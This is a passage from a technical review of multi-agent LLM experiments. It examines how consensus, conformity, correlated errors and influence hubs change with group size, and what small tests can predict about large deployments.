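The test would still correctly identify the leading word. Flint and colleagues report no pair whose leading word changes above 24 agents. Llama's reversal is already present at that size, though a test with five agents would have missed it. So for groups that reach consensus, premise 2 is a reasonable assumption at 24 agents about which word leads, but a poor one about how often that word wins.

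Testing a single group of 24 agents cannot show whether the threshold size is 2 or 10,000. Andrea Baronchelli, the study's senior author, says in Quadir's statement that researchers "have to sweep the range" of sizes. For GPT-4o and {White, African}, testing just two sizes, 10 and 100, would have revealed the trend.

### Independent evidence from other naming games

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, found the same shift in a naming game with different words and rules. A speaker names a word and a listener records it, and neither earns a reward. With GPT-4o and the words "Dog" and "Cat", the winner varied from run to run among 8 agents, but "Cat" won consistently among 800. This suggests that the trend is not limited to stereotypes or to the scoring in the earlier experiment.

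He explains it with a simple model in which each agent has a probability of saying each word. The speaker says one word at random according to its probabilities, and the listener's probabilities move a fraction α of the way towards that word. If agents sent their full probabilities instead, and no word had an advantage, an evenly divided group would stay evenly divided. Because they send single words, the group average takes random steps of about α/N, which accumulate until one word wins.

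A slight advantage for one word adds a steady push to these random steps. Let s be the strength of that advantage. By a standard calculation from population genetics, the favoured word wins from an even start with a probability of about

1/(1 + e^(−sN/α)).

For s/α = 0.01, this gives a chance of 52% with 8 agents and 99.97% with 800. If s is zero, the chance is 50% for every group size, so larger groups become predictable only if the agents treat the words at least slightly differently.

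This formula fits the GPT-4o results for {White, African} less well than the one based on √N. When fitted to the result for ten agents, it gives "White" less than a 0.01% chance of winning among 100 agents. The measured chance was 1.9%, and the √N formula gives 3.3%. The √N formula probably fits better because chance matters mainly at the start of a game with two stable words, whereas Tanaka's random steps matter until the end. Under both formulas the outcome approaches certainty as groups grow, but they differ greatly in how large a group that takes.

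De Nobili and colleagues criticise the earlier naming-game studies for treating the model as a black box and inferring its tendencies from the group's outcome. They measured two probabilities directly: π, that a listener accepts a proposed word it already knows, and φ, that it accepts one it doesn't know. When only two words remain, let u be the difference between the shares of agents that hold only the first word and only the second, and let z be the share that holds both. In the mean-field approximation,

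du/dt = (z/2)(3π − 2φ − 1)u.

A lead therefore grows if π is greater than (1 + 2φ)/3. Mistral's model accepted almost all known words and, after a brief early phase, almost no unknown ones, so leads grew about as fast as the equation allows. Llama 3.1 8B, at its most random setting, accepted about half of the unknown words early in a run, enough to make a lead shrink at first.

These two rates help explain whether a group agrees and how fast, but not which word it chooses, because they are averages over all words. The study therefore doesn't test whether larger groups become more predictable. It also reports that groups always reached consensus. That seems too strong, because with the least random setting, groups of 150 Phi-3 agents still held about 30 words each and had not agreed when the simulation ended after 175,000 encounters.

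Whether agents form a convention at all also varies between models. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) ran naming games with 24 agents and found that two models formed none. The models that did agree took between 1/2 and 1/28 as many encounters as the classical game. The benchmark used only one group size, so it is unclear whether the two models that failed to agree would do so in smaller groups.

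### How firmly a convention holds

Once a group has settled on a word, researchers can measure how firmly the convention holds by adding agents that always say the other word. The critical minority is the smallest share of such agents that makes the rest of the group switch. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) asked whether this share depends on N. They used agents with a memory of three encounters and four open models: Phi-4, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.2 3B and a version of DeepSeek-R1.

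As the group grew, the critical minority rose for some combinations of model and words and fell for others. In both cases it eventually settled at the value that the mean-field equations predict. A measurement in a small group can therefore make a convention look more or less secure than it would be in a large one, and the measurement can vary substantially from run to run.

Flint and colleagues attribute this to memory. In a small group, the same few agents keep meeting, so their memories are strongly correlated and a few chance choices can affect everyone. In a large group, the mix of memories changes predictably, as it does in the mean-field equations. It is therefore safe to apply a fixed percentage to a larger population only if the test group was large enough for the value to have settled.

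### Fixed partners and mixed models

In the main experiment of Flint and colleagues, any agent could meet any other. Passaro and colleagues used the same stored decision probabilities but gave agents fixed partners, in networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. In the sparsest networks, each agent had exactly four partners. Without Llama's two problem pairs, 42 combinations remained. In 40 of them, the same word won most runs in every network and at every size.

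Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. For {she, he}, the winner depended on who could meet whom, and the difference became clearer as the population grew.

| Agents | Everyone can meet everyone | Four fixed partners each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | "she" wins 95% of runs | "he" wins 71% of runs |
| 10,000 | "she" wins all runs | "he" wins 95% of runs |
| 100,000 | "she" wins all runs | "he" wins all runs |

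Larger populations became more predictable in both cases, but they settled on opposite words. A researcher who tested 100,000 agents without fixed partners could be certain of the outcome and still be wrong about a deployment in which each agent deals with the same four others. The tested group would be large enough, but premise 6 would fail because the group's surroundings differ from those in the deployment.

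Fixed partners also restored consensus for Llama with {old, young}. When each agent had four fixed partners, every run reached consensus at all sizes tested. When Passaro and colleagues kept the number of partners but reshuffled them before every encounter, no run did, so repeated contact with the same partners was necessary. Repeated contact wasn't enough for {less, more}, which reached consensus in only 10% of runs with 1,000 agents and in no runs with larger groups.

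Evidence on networks of live LLM agents comes from much smaller groups. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, varied the agents' memory in eight networks of 16 agents each. According to De Nobili and colleagues' summary, longer memory slowed agreement in decentralised networks but made agents in centralised networks settle faster into separate conventions. Nobody has shown whether this pattern persists in larger networks.

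Real populations may also mix several models. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, built groups of 24 in which half the agents ran a larger model and half ran a smaller one from the same family. Each model started with its own meaningless label in memory. The larger model's label won 67% to 83% of runs in the four families tested. With three models of similar size from different families, no label clearly dominated.

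Minegishi and colleagues also varied the size of groups that mixed three models, from 3 to 24 agents, and the larger model's label remained the favourite. If its advantage acts like the slight preference in Tanaka's model, it should win almost every time in a large population. This is a guess, because 24 agents is well below many of the threshold sizes that Flint and colleagues found for single-model populations.

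Flint and colleagues also tested a version of the game in which agents gave short reasons for their choices. Groups of neutral agents still developed preferences, which were still stronger in larger groups, but the cost of running the model limited group size. It is unclear whether reversals also still occur when agents give reasons. All their tests of how group size affects the choice of word used only two words. With more words, a small group might not show outcomes that each occur only rarely.

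The preferences in these experiments are also specific to the game. A group may settle on "gay" when its members first preferred "straight", but neither word earns more points or violates anyone's values. Flint and colleagues suggest that collusion, deception and cooperation may depend on group size too. Those behaviours usually bring real gains and losses, so the threshold sizes from the naming game are a reason to test them at several group sizes, but they don't show which sizes matter.

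## Groups that stop agreeing as they grow

The design of the naming game ensured premise 1, that each agent follows the same decision rule at every population size. This premise can fail when each agent reads everyone else's opinion, because the prompt grows with the group. The best-known test of this is the experiment by De Marzo and colleagues, the source of the earlier example of a mean-field calculation. It appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in *Science Advances* in August 2026.

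The two opinions are meaningless letters, "k" and "z", and the group starts evenly divided. The prompt lists all the other agents as the agent's friends, under random names, but leaves out the agent's own opinion. The agent has no memory and no instruction or reward for agreeing. The program swaps the two letters at random between steps so that a slight bias toward one letter cancels out.

De Marzo and colleagues ran groups of 50 agents for ten rounds, 20 times per model. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus groups became unanimous in every run, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku groups never did. Llama 3 70B groups moved towards agreement but didn't reach it within the ten rounds. In a separate test, 150 Llama agents that failed to agree split into two groups by opinion, and each group then faced a new choice. The groups kept splitting until they were small, and a group of 25 agents agreed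 quickly.

The S-shaped response curve from the mean-field calculation fitted every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which leaned slightly against small majorities. The researchers then fitted the majority force β at different group sizes, starting from ten agents. For most models, β fell once the list was long enough. A fall from 3 to 1.5, for example, would lower an agent's chance of joining a 60% majority from 77% to 65%. Premise 1 therefore fails, because the decision rule changes with group size even when the model and instructions stay the same.

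### Three regimes

Below β = 1 no majority lasts, as the mean-field equation showed. Above it a majority does last, but a few agents may keep dissenting. Even when all the others agree, an agent picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β). In a nearly unanimous group of N, that makes about Ne^(−2β) dissenters at any moment. The number is 1 when

β = (ln N)/2.

Above this second threshold, the last dissenter soon joins the majority through ordinary fluctuations. Below it, there are usually several dissenters, and they seldom all join the majority at once.

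| Outcome | 50 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| No lasting majority | β below 1 | β below 1 |
| Partial agreement | β from 1 to 1.96 | β from 1 to 3.45 |
| Full consensus | β above 1.96 | β above 3.45 |

De Marzo and colleagues set the second threshold at the point where a typical fluctuation is large enough to carry the group from its usual majority to unanimity. Strictly, this condition gives (ln 2N)/2, which is 0.35 higher than (ln N)/2, so (ln N)/2 is a rough boundary.

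The threshold at β = 1 is a real phase transition, while the one at β = (ln N)/2 is an apparent one, because it rises without limit as the group grows. A group with constant β therefore falls below it once N exceeds e^(2β), which is about 55 agents for β = 2. The critical group size, above which full consensus practically stops, can thus be finite even when premise 1 holds, and it is smaller if β decreases as the group grows.

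### How long agreement takes

Above the second threshold, the initial chance imbalance first grows into a clear majority, which, as before, takes a number of rounds proportional to ln N. Then nearly every dissenter who updates joins the majority, so the number of dissenters shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 per round, and removing the last one takes roughly another ln N rounds. Doubling the group therefore adds only a fixed number of rounds. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement times matched this prediction with β = 3.75, although if β stayed at that value, the time to agree would grow exponentially with group size beyond about 1,800 agents.

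Below the threshold, new dissenters appear as fast as old ones convert, and the group is unanimous only when every agent happens to agree at the same moment. If agents dissent almost independently, the probability of this is about e^(−Ne^(−2β)), so the time to reach unanimity grows exponentially with N. At β = 2, a settled group of 50 is unanimous about a third of the time and takes only a few rounds to reach unanimity. A group of 1,000 would need roughly 20 million rounds.

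That larger group would still mostly agree, with about 979 of its members sharing an opinion at any time. Under the splitting test, a split of 979 to 21 counts as a failure to agree, just as a split of 500 to 500 would.

Consensus time also depends on N in games where agents meet in pairs, but the pattern differs between games. The table converts the published results to rounds, each with as many interactions as there are agents. The last column shows what each law would imply if it held far beyond the sizes tested.

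| Game | Rounds to consensus grow as | Increase from 24 agents to a million |
|---|---|---|
| Two words, rewards for matching, Flint and colleagues | ln N | 4-fold |
| Larger and smaller models mixed, Minegishi and colleagues | N^0.3 to N^0.4 | 24-fold to 70-fold |
| Speaker and listener, no rewards, Tanaka | N | 42,000-fold |

The time to reach consensus typically grows as ln N when the agents' responses steadily push the group towards one word. In Tanaka's game, the group moves in random steps of about α/N, where α is the size of a listener's adjustment, so going from an even split to consensus takes about (N/α)² steps, or N/α² rounds. His experiments with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 came close to this law. Minegishi and colleagues based their law on groups of 3 to 24 agents, which is too narrow a range to justify a forecast for a million.

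### The critical sizes and Dunbar's number

De Marzo and colleagues estimate a critical group size of about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was well above 3.45 at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested, so its critical size is unknown. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* reports the same figures from the published version.

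For most group sizes, the average time to agreement comes from five runs, but GPT-4 Turbo had only three runs at 500 agents and one at 1,000. One success in one run is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%, by the usual 95% standard. The critical sizes depend mainly on the fitted β, which is better evidence than one run, but an error of 0.35 in β can change them by up to a factor of two. Llama 3 70B had a very different response curve with two of the five prompts, so its limit of 30 may apply only to the prompt used.

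The paper compares these limits with Dunbar's number, the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's estimate of how many stable relationships a person can maintain, and puts that number at about 200. Among the models with a measured limit, critical size grew roughly exponentially with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in 57 subjects. The human value lay close to this curve. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a press release from the University of Konstanz, goes further, concluding that LLMs are significantly better than people at reaching a shared solution.

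The comparison doesn't support that conclusion. Dunbar's number concerns relationships that people keep up over years, whereas these agents have no memory or relationships. Each agent also gets a complete list of everyone's current choice, and no humans performed the same task. A thousand people who could see a running tally might easily agree on a letter, but that wouldn't show that each of them could maintain a thousand friendships. The correlation with MMLU is more informative because it compares models on the same task, but it covers only a handful of models.

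De Marzo warns against reading the result as evidence that agents can collaborate on complex tasks. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, also reports that he expects goals or rewards would make coordination easier.

### Reading a long list

All ten models in the experiment date from 2023 or the first half of 2024. Itkin measured β again with the original prompt on six models, some of them much newer. He also disputes what a critical size means. The equation m = tanh(βm) doesn't contain N, and it has a solution with a lasting majority at any fixed β above 1. He concludes that a finite critical size can exist only if β falls to 1 as the list grows, and he attributes any such fall to how agents read long lists.

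| Model | β as the list grows | Itkin: β reaches 1 at | De Marzo and colleagues: critical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 | follows even weak majorities at every size | never | not tested |
| DeepSeek | steady at about 1.9 | never | not tested |
| GPT-4o | falls | about 900 | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | falls slowly | about 1,600 | about 1,000 |
| Llama 70B (3.3 for Itkin, 3 in the original) | falls | about 1,600 | about 30 |

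The last two columns use different definitions of consensus. Itkin means a lasting majority, which requires β above 1, while the original paper means unanimity, which requires β above (ln N)/2. With DeepSeek's β of 1.9, about 97% of agents would share an opinion in a group of any size, so Itkin reports no size limit. By the original definition, the limit would be e^3.8, or about 45 agents. A lasting majority is enough for a convention that tolerates a few exceptions, but not for a procedure that needs every agent's approval.

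The definitions don't explain everything, because GPT-4 Turbo's β was around 3.5 at 1,000 agents in the original experiment, and a slow decline would hardly take it to 1 by 1,600. Itkin says his method overestimates β in small groups, and he doesn't claim to match the original sizes. His figures for where each model fails are less convincing than his evidence that some models lose track of weak majorities and others don't.

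Itkin tested the reading explanation by giving the agents a count. An agent in a group of 1,000, for example, might be told "530 support k and 470 support z", so it would no longer need to work out the majority from the list. With the count, β should stop falling with N if reading is the problem, but keep falling if agents conform less in large groups for some other reason. GPT-4o's β stopped falling. DeepSeek's β, which was already steady, didn't change.

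Other controls suggest that trouble with reading isn't the only cause. When Itkin asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, without asking it to choose one, β didn't fall with N either. De Marzo and colleagues also asked their models to find the most frequent letter in a sequence, with each letter's share between 40% and 60%. GPT-4o was right 82.5% of the time with 51 letters and 76% with 501. On the S-shaped curve, 76% corresponds to a β of about 6.5, far above the roughly 2.2 at which GPT-4o groups stopped becoming unanimous. GPT-3.5 Turbo found the most frequent letter among 501 80% of the time, yet it barely followed majorities in groups as small as 20.

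These models can usually find the majority in a long list when asked to. When asked for an opinion, some of them rely on the majority less as the list grows, unless the prompt states the count. The control results fit the explanation that an agent doesn't work out the majority unless the task calls for it. This is narrower than the descriptions given by De Marzo and colleagues, who call the effect social, and Itkin, who calls it perceptual. If the narrower explanation is right, stating the count would restore premise 1. It would not guarantee unanimity, because agents with a constant β of 2 would still reach their limit at a group size of about 55.

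### Newer models and other tasks

Tests on more recent models do not show a general decline in β. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, replaced the letters with real opinions, such as renewable energy against fossil fuels. Their curve includes a bias h towards one opinion:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

They measured β and h for Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini with lists for 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500 agents. As the list grew, β stayed level or rose slightly, contrary to the earlier finding, and the size of h tended to fall. They suggest that a longer list outweighs the model's own preference. Part of the fall in h may be arithmetic, because the preference enters the formula as the product βh, and if that product stays the same while β rises, h has to shrink.

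The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the models, the opinions and the description of the other agents all differed. But a small test can be as misleading when β rises with group size as when it falls. A group that starts with the opinion its members disfavour can stay there if their bias h is small enough. In the mean-field equation, the limit on h is 0.27 at β = 2 and 0.43 at β = 3, so agents with a bias of 0.35 would return to their preferred opinion at β = 2 but could remain stuck at β = 3. If β rose from 2 to 3 between the tested size and the deployed size, the test would miss the problem.

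Large groups of agents don't reliably agree even when agreement is their explicit goal. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), groups of 4, 8 and 16 Qwen3 agents tried to settle on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with its own number and sent a proposal with reasons to all the others in every round. A run succeeded if at least two thirds of the agents voted to stop within 50 rounds and all of them then held the same number, which had to be one of the starting numbers. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen, and most failed runs ran out of time.

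This decline is much gentler than it would be if each agent failed independently, in which case a 46.6% success rate for four agents would imply about 5% for sixteen. The agents evidently help one another converge, but not enough to offset the larger number that must agree. Berdoz and colleagues tested only a fourfold range of group sizes and two models from one family, so the trend may not continue.

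*Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) found the opposite trend. Agents had to agree on red or blue, and each earned slightly more if the group chose the colour that agent preferred. An agent saw the colours of its neighbours in a network but could send messages to everyone. Across six open models, groups of 20 agents reached consensus in 29 of 180 games, and groups of 36 did so in 63 of 180. With Mistral Large, the number rose from 10 of 30 games to 28 of 30. Without messages, however, Mistral Large agents reached consensus in five games with 20 agents and one with 36.

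Two sizes can't establish a trend, and three of the six models never agreed at either size. But the result is enough to reject a simple rule that groups with global information agree less as they grow. ChatGPT 5.6-sol, the newest model in the study, reached consensus in 129 of 180 games with 36 agents. Each agent saw only its neighbours' colours and, in some conditions, messages from them. Jones and colleagues didn't report how this model's results change with group size.

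### Why lists and meetings give opposite results

Flint and colleagues found that larger groups become more predictable, while De Marzo and colleagues found that larger groups stop agreeing. Flint and colleagues attribute the contrast to information, since their agents see only their own encounters and De Marzo's see the whole population. This partly explains the contrast, because a list of the whole population grows with N and a memory of five encounters doesn't. It can't fully explain it, because even a constant β gives a finite critical size.

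The studies also differ in what they measure. The naming game tests which word wins in groups that agree, while the list experiment tests whether a group agrees at all. In both, random fluctuations shrink as the group grows, so outcomes that depend on them become rare. This makes larger groups look more orderly in the naming game, where they rarely settle on the weaker word, and less orderly in the list experiment, where they rarely reach unanimity at moderate β.

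Consensus is also easier to maintain in most of the naming games, where a stray use of the other word usually dies out. In contrast, an agent with β = 2 that sees a unanimous list still dissents about 2% of the time, so a large group almost always contains some dissenters. With the word pair {less, more}, large Llama groups behaved more like the β = 2 agents. Small disturbances to either consensus grow, and these groups also stopped agreeing.

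The different criteria for consensus widen the gap. Flint and colleagues count a run as reaching consensus when 98% of recent pairings match. A list-reading group with β = 2.5 would meet that threshold at any size, because about 98.6% of random pairs would hold the same opinion. Under the unanimity rule, the same group would have a critical size of about 150.

Finally, Flint and colleagues chose word pairs known to provoke biases, while De Marzo and colleagues removed bias by swapping the letters. When there is no bias, as in Tanaka's model, chance decides the winner at every group size, but bias can make list-reading groups predictable too. In the 2026 experiment with real opinions, evenly divided groups of 50 Gemma agents consistently moved towards "gender self-identification" rather than "biological sex classification".

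One agent is enough to measure β for a planned deployment of a given size. For a group of 1,000, that agent can read an invented list of 999 opinions. A list of a million opinions would run to millions of tokens, so a system of that size would probably show each agent a count or a sample instead. If each agent saw a random sample of 50 opinions, agents with an underlying β of 2 would respond on average as if β were about 1.9, whatever the size of the population. A test with samples of 50 would measure the rule these agents follow, while a test with the full list of 999 would provide little information about their system.

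## Shared errors and dominant agents

In nearly all the experiments so far, every agent in a group ran the same model. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more copies doesn't average them away. This is a problem for premise 4, which assumes that agents' errors are independent enough to cancel. Even independent errors may not cancel if a few agents have far more influence than the rest.

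### Equally correlated agents

Suppose each of N agents makes an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The variance of the summed errors contains N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing the sum by N gives the average error and divides the variance by N²:

variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²]/N² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

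The second term shrinks as N grows, but the first doesn't contain N. An average over n independent agents would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent agents,

n = N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ],

which never exceeds 1/ρ when ρ is positive. The idea is older than language models. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones.

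With ρ = 0.1, 50 agents count as 8.5 and a million count as 10. The other 999,950 agents add the equivalent of 1.5.

Such a correlation is easy to miss within a single run. Each agent's error can be split into a common part with variance ρσ², shared by every agent in the run, and a private part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Only the private parts make the agents' answers scatter around their average. A researcher who judged precision from the scatter among a million answers would expect the average to be off by about 0.001σ, but the typical error is 0.32σ. Adding agents reduces the expected error but leaves the actual error almost unchanged.

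Repeating the run helps only if the error the agents share varies between runs. If it is a fixed misconception in the model, it appears in every run, and the researcher has to compare the answers with the truth to find it.

If 50 test agents and a million deployed agents share the same error, the test can still predict the deployed average well, including the error. The forecast fails if the shared error changes between the test and deployment, for instance because the provider has updated the model. In either case, the test does not support a claim that the larger group will be more accurate.

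### Shared causes and interaction

Agents can share an error because they run the same weights or because their models learned from overlapping data. They may also have the same prompt template or use a search tool that gives them all the same outdated page. When a provider updates a model, any new fault appears at once in every agent that runs it.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) distinguishes such common exposure from contagion, in which a failure spreads from one agent to others. Contagion can strongly correlate agents that start with no shared error. In Pólya's urn, the choices of any two agents have a correlation of 1/3, so a million agents are equivalent to about three independent ones. The correlation disappears if the agents cannot see the tally of earlier choices.

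Agents with shared weights would make correlated errors even if they never communicated, so a researcher can separate the effect of shared weights from contagion by questioning the agents in isolation and then letting them interact. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, where bias outweighed the influence of neighbours, isolated agents would have agreed almost as much as interacting ones. Restricting messages between agents can limit contagion, but it doesn't correct a fault they already share.

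### How strongly models' errors correlate

Copies of one model show the strongest correlation. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open models to judge whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model judged every item ten times, with some randomness in its output. On a set of answers that were half right and half wrong, two judgments of the same item by the same model correlated at 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and the prompt.

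In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 trials in which one agent handed work to another, and varied the models the agents used. A program scored both agents by fixed rules. When both ran the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, both failed in 90% of the trials in which at least one failed. The association between their failures weakened when the second agent ran a different model, but using a model from a different company made no significant further difference. Because the handoff was the same throughout, the weaker association suggests that sharing a model was one cause of the joint failures.

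Different models also make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer an average of 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. Pairs from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, as did pairs with the same architecture on the leaderboard that recorded it. Accurate models also agreed more with one another, even after accounting for these similarities.

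Models can easily share wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are tempting to almost everyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) therefore accounts for how often other models' wrong answers coincided on the same question. Pairs among its 38 models still failed together more often than this would predict. Part of the excess could come from questions that are hard for every model.

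In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested that explanation. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence implied, contradicted or left open another, and Kohli scored them against the majority of 100 human annotators. He then simulated independent models with the same error rates at each level of difficulty, measured by how much the annotators disagreed. A majority vote of the simulated models was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a majority vote of the real models and 71.8% for the best single model. Difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall. Some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible readings that the models share, since the annotators disagreed about many of the sentences.

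*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared small open models with some of the strongest commercial ones on picking the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would.

| Group | Mean correlation of errors | Counts as | Limit for any number of agents |
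|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judgments by one model, Zhang and Martinez | 0.50 to 0.93 | 1.1 to 1.8 | 1.1 to 2 |
| Nine models from seven families, Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Five small open models with two prompts each, Hossain and colleagues | 0.21 | 3.5 | about 5 |
| Three strong models from three companies, Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The last column assumes that added agents would be as correlated as those tested. The effective number describes the variance of an average. As Hossain and colleagues point out, it does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. The three strong models count as fewer independent judges than the ten open ones, but their majority was right far more often.

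A majority vote can still be less accurate than the best model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Numerical decisions show a similar pattern. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between price and true value. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging across any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010. Pairs of more capable models were more correlated, whether or not they came from the same company. The trend is uncertain with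 only seven models, but Kim and colleagues found the same relation in much larger datasets.

### When a few agents carry much of the weight

Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the agents' shares of the total influence, which add up to 1. If their errors are independent, the variance of the weighted average is

σ²(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N²).

With equal shares this is σ²/N, the usual result. With unequal shares, the effective number of agents is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares.

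Gabaix (2011) used this formula in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* to explain why whole economies fluctuate. If a million equal firms each varied independently by 12% a year, the economy would vary by only 0.012%. But real firms differ enormously in size. With the 2008 sales of US firms, the formula gives 0.63%, about what 360 equal firms would produce. Gabaix also found that shocks specific to the 100 largest firms appear to explain about a third of the variation in US output growth.

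How fast fluctuations shrink depends on how common very large members are. Suppose the fraction of members larger than x falls as x^(−ζ). The largest of N members then has a typical size of N^(1/ζ), while the total grows in proportion to N if ζ is above 1. The largest member's share therefore falls as N^(1/ζ − 1). For ζ between 1 and 2, the fluctuations of the total fall at the same rate, which is slower than 1/√N. At ζ = 1, which is close to the value for US firms, the fluctuations fall only as 1/ln N.

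The table applies this to agents that choose independently between A and B at even odds. The k-th most influential agent has 1/k of the influence of the first, which corresponds to ζ = 1.

| Agents | Share of the most influential agent | Effective number | Standard deviation of the weighted share choosing A | The same with equal influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 26% | 9 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 13% | 34 | 0.086 | 0.016 |
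| 1,000,000 | 7% | 126 | 0.045 | 0.0005 |

Going from 25 agents to a million reduces the fluctuations by a factor of about 4 instead of 200. A small test can also miss the most influential agents. The top 100 of the million hold 36% of the influence, but a random sample of 50 would include one of them only about once in 200 attempts.

A member can also be influential because of its position in a network. *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues, 2012) models industries that buy inputs from one another. If one industry supplies all the others, its shocks reach the whole economy and the fluctuations never average out. If no industry supplies more than a fixed multiple of the average, the 1/√N rule holds again, whether the network has few links or many.

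The US economy lies between these cases. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that its fluctuations fall more slowly than N^(−0.15), where N is the number of industries. A hundredfold increase in N would then at most halve the fluctuations, whereas the 1/√N rule would divide them by ten. Their estimate counts indirect suppliers, because an industry with few customers can matter a lot if those customers supply many others. An agent with few readers could be important for the same reason, if one of them writes a summary for the whole population.

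Teams with a manager agent have a hub by design, as do systems in which one agent maintains a shared memory. Open populations can develop hubs without anyone planning them. On Moltbook, *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) found a median of 5 connections per agent and a maximum of 16,879. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (equality) to 1 (complete concentration), and found that upvotes were more concentrated than posts, at 0.99 compared with 0.60.

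These hubs may be weaker than the figures suggest. The leading agent among the million in the table has 7% of the influence, while the leading agent in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* had 1.3% of the total PageRank, a measure that gives more credit for attention from influential agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that the leading agents' share of PageRank dropped sharply after the first few days, and that different agents led on different days. De Marzo and colleagues' study of Moltbook found that, over the full period, a power law with a cutoff fits comments per post better than a pure power law. If influence has a similar cutoff that stays fixed as the population grows, the 1/√N rule eventually applies. All four studies of hubs measured attention, which may differ from influence over what other agents decide.

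### What mixing models can repair

Ross and colleagues split an agent's error into a part that all agents share, a part that only copies of the same model share and a private part. Call their variances P, F and A, and let s₁, s₂ and so on be the shares of agents that run each model. If all agents have equal influence, the variance of the average error is

P + F(s₁² + s₂² + …) + A/N.

Mixing models reduces only the middle term, and it works best when no model dominates. Suppose P = 0.1, F = 0.3 and A = 0.6.

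| Models in use | A million agents count as |
|---|---|
| One | 2.5 |
| Four, run by 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of agents | 3.9 |
| Four, run by 25% each | 5.7 |
| A very large number, run by equal shares | 10 |

Experiments confirm that diversity among agents can matter more than the number of agents. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that two different agents could match or beat 16 identical ones. Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six strong commercial ones, which raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. The errors of the open models and those of the commercial models had a correlation of only 0.07.

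More independence did not always improve accuracy. On one dataset, the mixed group's majority was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%. On a second dataset, where the strong models had less of an advantage, the mixed group was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

Which differences matter is less clear. The results of Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that company names are a poor guide. Tieman and Markou had more success using a compression program to measure how much the sequences in two models' written answers have in common. Pairs with less in common shared fewer failures on all ten sets of questions, after allowing for meaning and ability. Evidence on varying the prompt is mixed. Yang and colleagues found that giving agents different personas improved voting by 1 to 6 percentage points on arithmetic and science questions, but Hossain and colleagues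 found that, on their main dataset, errors were as correlated across two prompt styles as within one.

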